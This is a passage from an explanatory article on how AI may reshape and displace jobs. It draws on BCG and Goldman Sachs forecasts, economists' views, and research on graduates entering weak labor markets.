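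BCG expects AI to change many more jobs than it eliminates. Over two to three years it would reshape 50% to 55% of them. People would keep their jobs but do different work in them, BCG's Matthew Kropp explained in CBS News' *AI will affect more than half of all U.S. jobs*. (BCG sells advice on reorganizing companies, so it has something to gain from a large number here.)

A reshaped job can still be harder for a beginner to get. BCG expects entry-level jobs to decline in the short term as AI takes over routine work, then return in a more demanding form, with beginners supervising AI and handling exceptions. It describes hiring freezes that outpace AI's results as "a temporary phase". That agrees with Matos, but it is the consultants' opinion rather than a finding from BCG's model, which doesn't include hiring.

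### Goldman's forecast and the importance of speed

In March 2026 Goldman expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers over about ten years and to raise the unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage point. The second number is much smaller than the first because most displaced workers find other jobs. A simple version of the arithmetic is

extra unemployed = workers displaced per year × years each takes to find work

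Displacing 6.5% of 165 million workers over ten years means about 1.1 million a year. If each takes a year to find work, 1.1 million are unemployed at any one time, or about 0.6% of the labor force. If AI displaces the same total number of workers over five years, twice as many are unemployed at any one time, and the unemployment rate rises by about 1.3 points.

Goldman's own scenarios follow a similar pattern. According to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, a newsletter article on its January analysis, unemployment rises by about 1.2 percentage points if companies adopt AI faster or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did. If both happen, it rises by 2.4 percentage points, or about 4 million people. If BCG's upper figure were read as a forecast, it would mean about 5 million people displaced each year.

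Goldman Sachs has since raised its estimate of displacement to 9%. Joseph Briggs said on the bank's podcast that this would be 15 million workers over ten years and would still add less than one point to unemployment in any given year. The old and new estimates both assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so the increase doesn't come from expecting larger productivity gains. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said on the same podcast that he expected net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years. Unlike Goldman's estimate, his subtracts new jobs, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.

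Goldman expects the unemployment to be temporary because past technologies created new kinds of work. Its economists noted that only 40% of workers today are in occupations that existed 85 years ago (Edwards, 2026, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*). But the forecast depends on AI resembling those technologies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He has since put more weight on the possibility that people will concentrate on whatever part of a job AI can't do. Much of the disagreement is about how long AI will leave such a part, and historical evidence isn't enough to resolve it.

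Displacement may not be spread evenly over the decade. Lichtenberg reported that Briggs found companies tend to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during expansions, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Four downturns are a small sample, and recessions destroy routine jobs for other reasons too. But the pattern makes sense if dismissing people is expensive, because a firm may keep a slightly unprofitable employee until a downturn leaves it unable to absorb the loss.

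Goldman forecasts economic growth of 2.4% and no recession in 2027, and expects the larger effects of AI in "subsequent years", according to Lichtenberg. If that is right, the view that AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs may hold only in a healthy economy. In the next recession, layoffs could catch up with the decline in hiring, and beginners would then compete with experienced people who had just lost their jobs.

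### What a late start costs

A weak job market can reduce graduates' earnings long after it ends. The best-known evidence comes from people who graduated into recessions. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian men who left college between 1976 and 1995. Those who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first than those who graduated in normal times. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten, for a total loss of nearly half a year's pay.

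People who graduated in recessions started at lower-paying employers and caught up mainly by moving to better ones. Graduates today may find that harder, since American workers in AI-exposed jobs are switching employers less often. Junior jobs also come back after a recession, but if AI has permanently replaced some of them, graduates who miss out can't simply apply again in three years. However, a recession hurts nearly every kind of employer, while AI has left plenty of occupations for graduates to enter. The loss could therefore be smaller than in a recession for most graduates, but last longer for those who trained for the exposed jobs.

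In Goldman's October research on people who had lost their jobs, Pierfrancesco Mei used a government survey of more than 15,000 displaced workers. Lichtenberg reported that those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra delay in getting back to full-time work was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger workers.

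(The survey shows that these people's occupations were exposed to AI, not that AI was the reason they lost their jobs.)

Earlier waves of technology had a similar pattern. Over the ten years after technology displaced them, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as other displaced workers. Mei thinks workers who had spent less time in the lost job did better because their skills were less specific to one occupation. In April, Lichtenberg (2026) concluded from Goldman's historical findings that recent graduates might be the best equipped to cope with the disruption. That is a fair reading for graduates who are laid off, but not for those who never get hired.

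### The advice to workers

Matos told CBS News that employers wanted people who accept risk and enjoy continuous learning, which he called "a personality trait as much as it's a skill-set". Clarence Lee said workers should learn what AI can do and identify which skills remain uniquely human.

There is some evidence that learning about AI helps. The newsletter article on Goldman's scenarios also describes a study in which graduates with AI-relevant skills found jobs faster and earned more after ChatGPT's release. These graduates may differ from others in ways that employers value anyway, so their AI skills may not fully explain the results. In a survey by BCG (2026), 72% of workers said AI had considerably changed the skills their roles required. Matos's advice is harder to test, and harder to follow if he is right that it's partly a matter of personality.

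Lee's advice to concentrate on human skills has a drawback, which Neil Thompson of MIT explained on Goldman's podcast. When spell-checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading, the remaining proofreaders earned more, but there were fewer of them. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of taxi driving, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and pay fell. Workers who move toward tasks AI can't do may therefore earn more, but in an occupation that has fewer jobs and is harder to enter. This suits experienced employees better than beginners, who have to get hired before they can learn most of the skills they need.

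Goldman found that students are increasingly choosing majors that lead to jobs with less AI exposure and stronger growth. This could help them more than a better attitude to risk would, if today's exposure scores are still accurate when they graduate.
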